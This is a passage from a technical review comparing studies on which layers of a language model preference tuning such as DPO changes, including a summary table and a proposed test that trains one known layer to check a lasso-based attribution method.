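*GRAFT*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports the same peaks as *MENTIS* and the same accuracy at telling safe from unsafe prompts. It also uses the same number of prompts and model pairs, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence. In *GRAFT*, preference tuning affects value-laden concepts 20 to 46 times as much as factual ones, compared with about 1.2 times in *MENTIS*, which uses a different version of torsion for this comparison. If the version used affects the results for concepts this much, it could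 also affect the results for layers.

### Few weights doesn't mean few layers

Preference tuning also appears to change relatively few individual weights. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces this observation to earlier work by Mukherjee and colleagues and proposes an explanation. DPO raises the probability of one response and lowers that of another. Where the responses share tokens, the opposing updates partly cancel, so many weights receive almost no net update. The paper also argues that only a small share of the preference pairs determines the final change.

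The argument approximates the model's outputs as depending linearly on the weight changes, so it may not describe longer training well. It also gives no reason for the remaining updates to be concentrated in a few layers, because shared tokens pass through every layer. Chaudhury's model has about 60 million weights per layer. If one weight in ten changed and the changes were spread evenly, about 6 million weights would change in each layer. A tuning method can therefore change a small fraction of the weights and still change every layer.

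### Which disagreements are real

The table collects the answers. Layer numbers follow each paper's own counting.

| Source | Model | Tuning | What it measures | Layers named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhury | Llama-3.2-1B | Several methods, including DPO | Patch effect; lasso on distances | Middle layers; layer 8 of 16 |
| *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* | Three models | Six preference methods | How readable preferences are | Early-to-middle or middle-to-late |
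| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | DPO with adapters | Loss after training one block | Blocks within 3–19 of 32 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | DPO with adapters | Loss after training one block | Blocks within 9–21 of 28 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | DPO | Win rate after training one layer | Bottom layer |
| Shi and colleagues | Llama 2-7B, Mistral-7B | Example answers | Which weight changes the model needs | 169 of 225 matrices |
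| Zhao and colleagues | OLMo2-13B | Example answers | Size of weight change | Last layers |
| Zhao and colleagues | OLMo2-7B | Example answers | Accuracy after training one block | Second fifth |
| *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* | Many models | Example answers | Link between weight change and accuracy | About 60% depth |
| Das and colleagues | Five model families | DPO | Spread of activations; changes in prediction | Last ten |
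| *MENTIS* and *GRAFT* | Four models | Preference tuning | Peak change in torsion | 14, 20 or about 30 |

Most of these answers can be true together, because the layers that change most are not necessarily the best ones to train. This is why the finding about final layers in *SPINAL* is compatible with Chen and colleagues' finding about middle blocks.

The two studies conflict over where DPO's gradients are largest. The gradient at a layer measures how strongly training pushes on its weights. Das and colleagues reported that the last ten layers receive 56% to 64% of the total squared gradient. In a network of about 30 layers, an even spread would give them about a third. Chen and colleagues found the largest gradients at layers 14 to 17 in Qwen, with lower values in late layers. In Llama, gradients were high from the early to the middle layers and dropped after layer 21.

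Differences in method may explain part of this conflict. Chen and colleagues recorded gradients only for their attention adapters and only for the first 95 steps. Their analysis was exploratory and used an earlier version of their code. Das and colleagues averaged over the last epoch of training. Recording gradients for all weights throughout a single DPO run would show whether the location depends on the stage of training or the type of weight.

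Another real disagreement is that Chen and colleagues' trained Llama models ranked differently by loss than by AI judges' scores. A researcher who wants to know where to train therefore has to decide first what counts as success.

Layer 8 is just past halfway up Chaudhury's model. The corresponding depth in Llama-3.1-8B falls within the region where training one block worked well. This mildly supports an effect somewhere in the middle, but the region covers half the network, so a randomly chosen layer would fall within it half the time. None of these studies singles out one middle layer for preference tuning.

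### Training a known layer

The most direct test of the lasso would use models in which we already know which layer fine-tuning changed. A researcher could take Llama-3.2-1B, freeze every layer except one, run DPO, and apply Chaudhury's full procedure to the result. Training each of the 16 layers alone, with three random seeds, requires 48 runs. Chen and colleagues completed 77 adapter runs in about 22 GPU-hours, on models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. At that pace, 48 runs would take about 14 GPU-hours, and probably less for a model this small.

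If fine-tuning changed only layer t, the two models' activations are identical below layer t, so patching the tuned model's activations into the base model there does nothing. From layer t upwards, a patch at every position makes the base model's output identical to the tuned model's, because the remaining layers are the same in both. The patching curve must therefore be zero below layer t, jump to the full difference at layer t and stay there. A peak in the middle would mean that the code has a bug or that the patch covered only some positions.

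The lasso has a harder task because a later layer that carries the change forward could predict the outcome better than layer t does. It can't select the layers below t, where every distance is zero. Choosing at random among the layers with nonzero distances would be right in about 21% of the models on average, so the lasso should have to do much better than that.

Chen and colleagues' exploratory analysis comes close to this setup. They trained adapters only in the middle block, then used cosine similarity to compare the base and tuned activations at the last token of 256 held-out prompts. In both models, the difference appeared around the start of the trained block and continued through the later layers. Qwen's adapters were in layers 10 to 18, but its activations could differ from the base model's in layers 10 to 27, so half of the layers a lasso could select have unchanged weights.

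In this simple version of the test, a researcher could find the trained layer without regression by looking for the first layer with a nonzero distance. A more realistic version would start from a model with every layer tuned, keep the full weight change at one layer, and reduce the changes at the other layers to a tenth of their size. This needs no further training, and all the layers from the first upwards would have nonzero distances. The test should also include models in which every layer keeps the same fraction of its change. If the lasso still selects a single middle layer in those models, the same result for the original pair is very weak evidence of where preference tuning acted.
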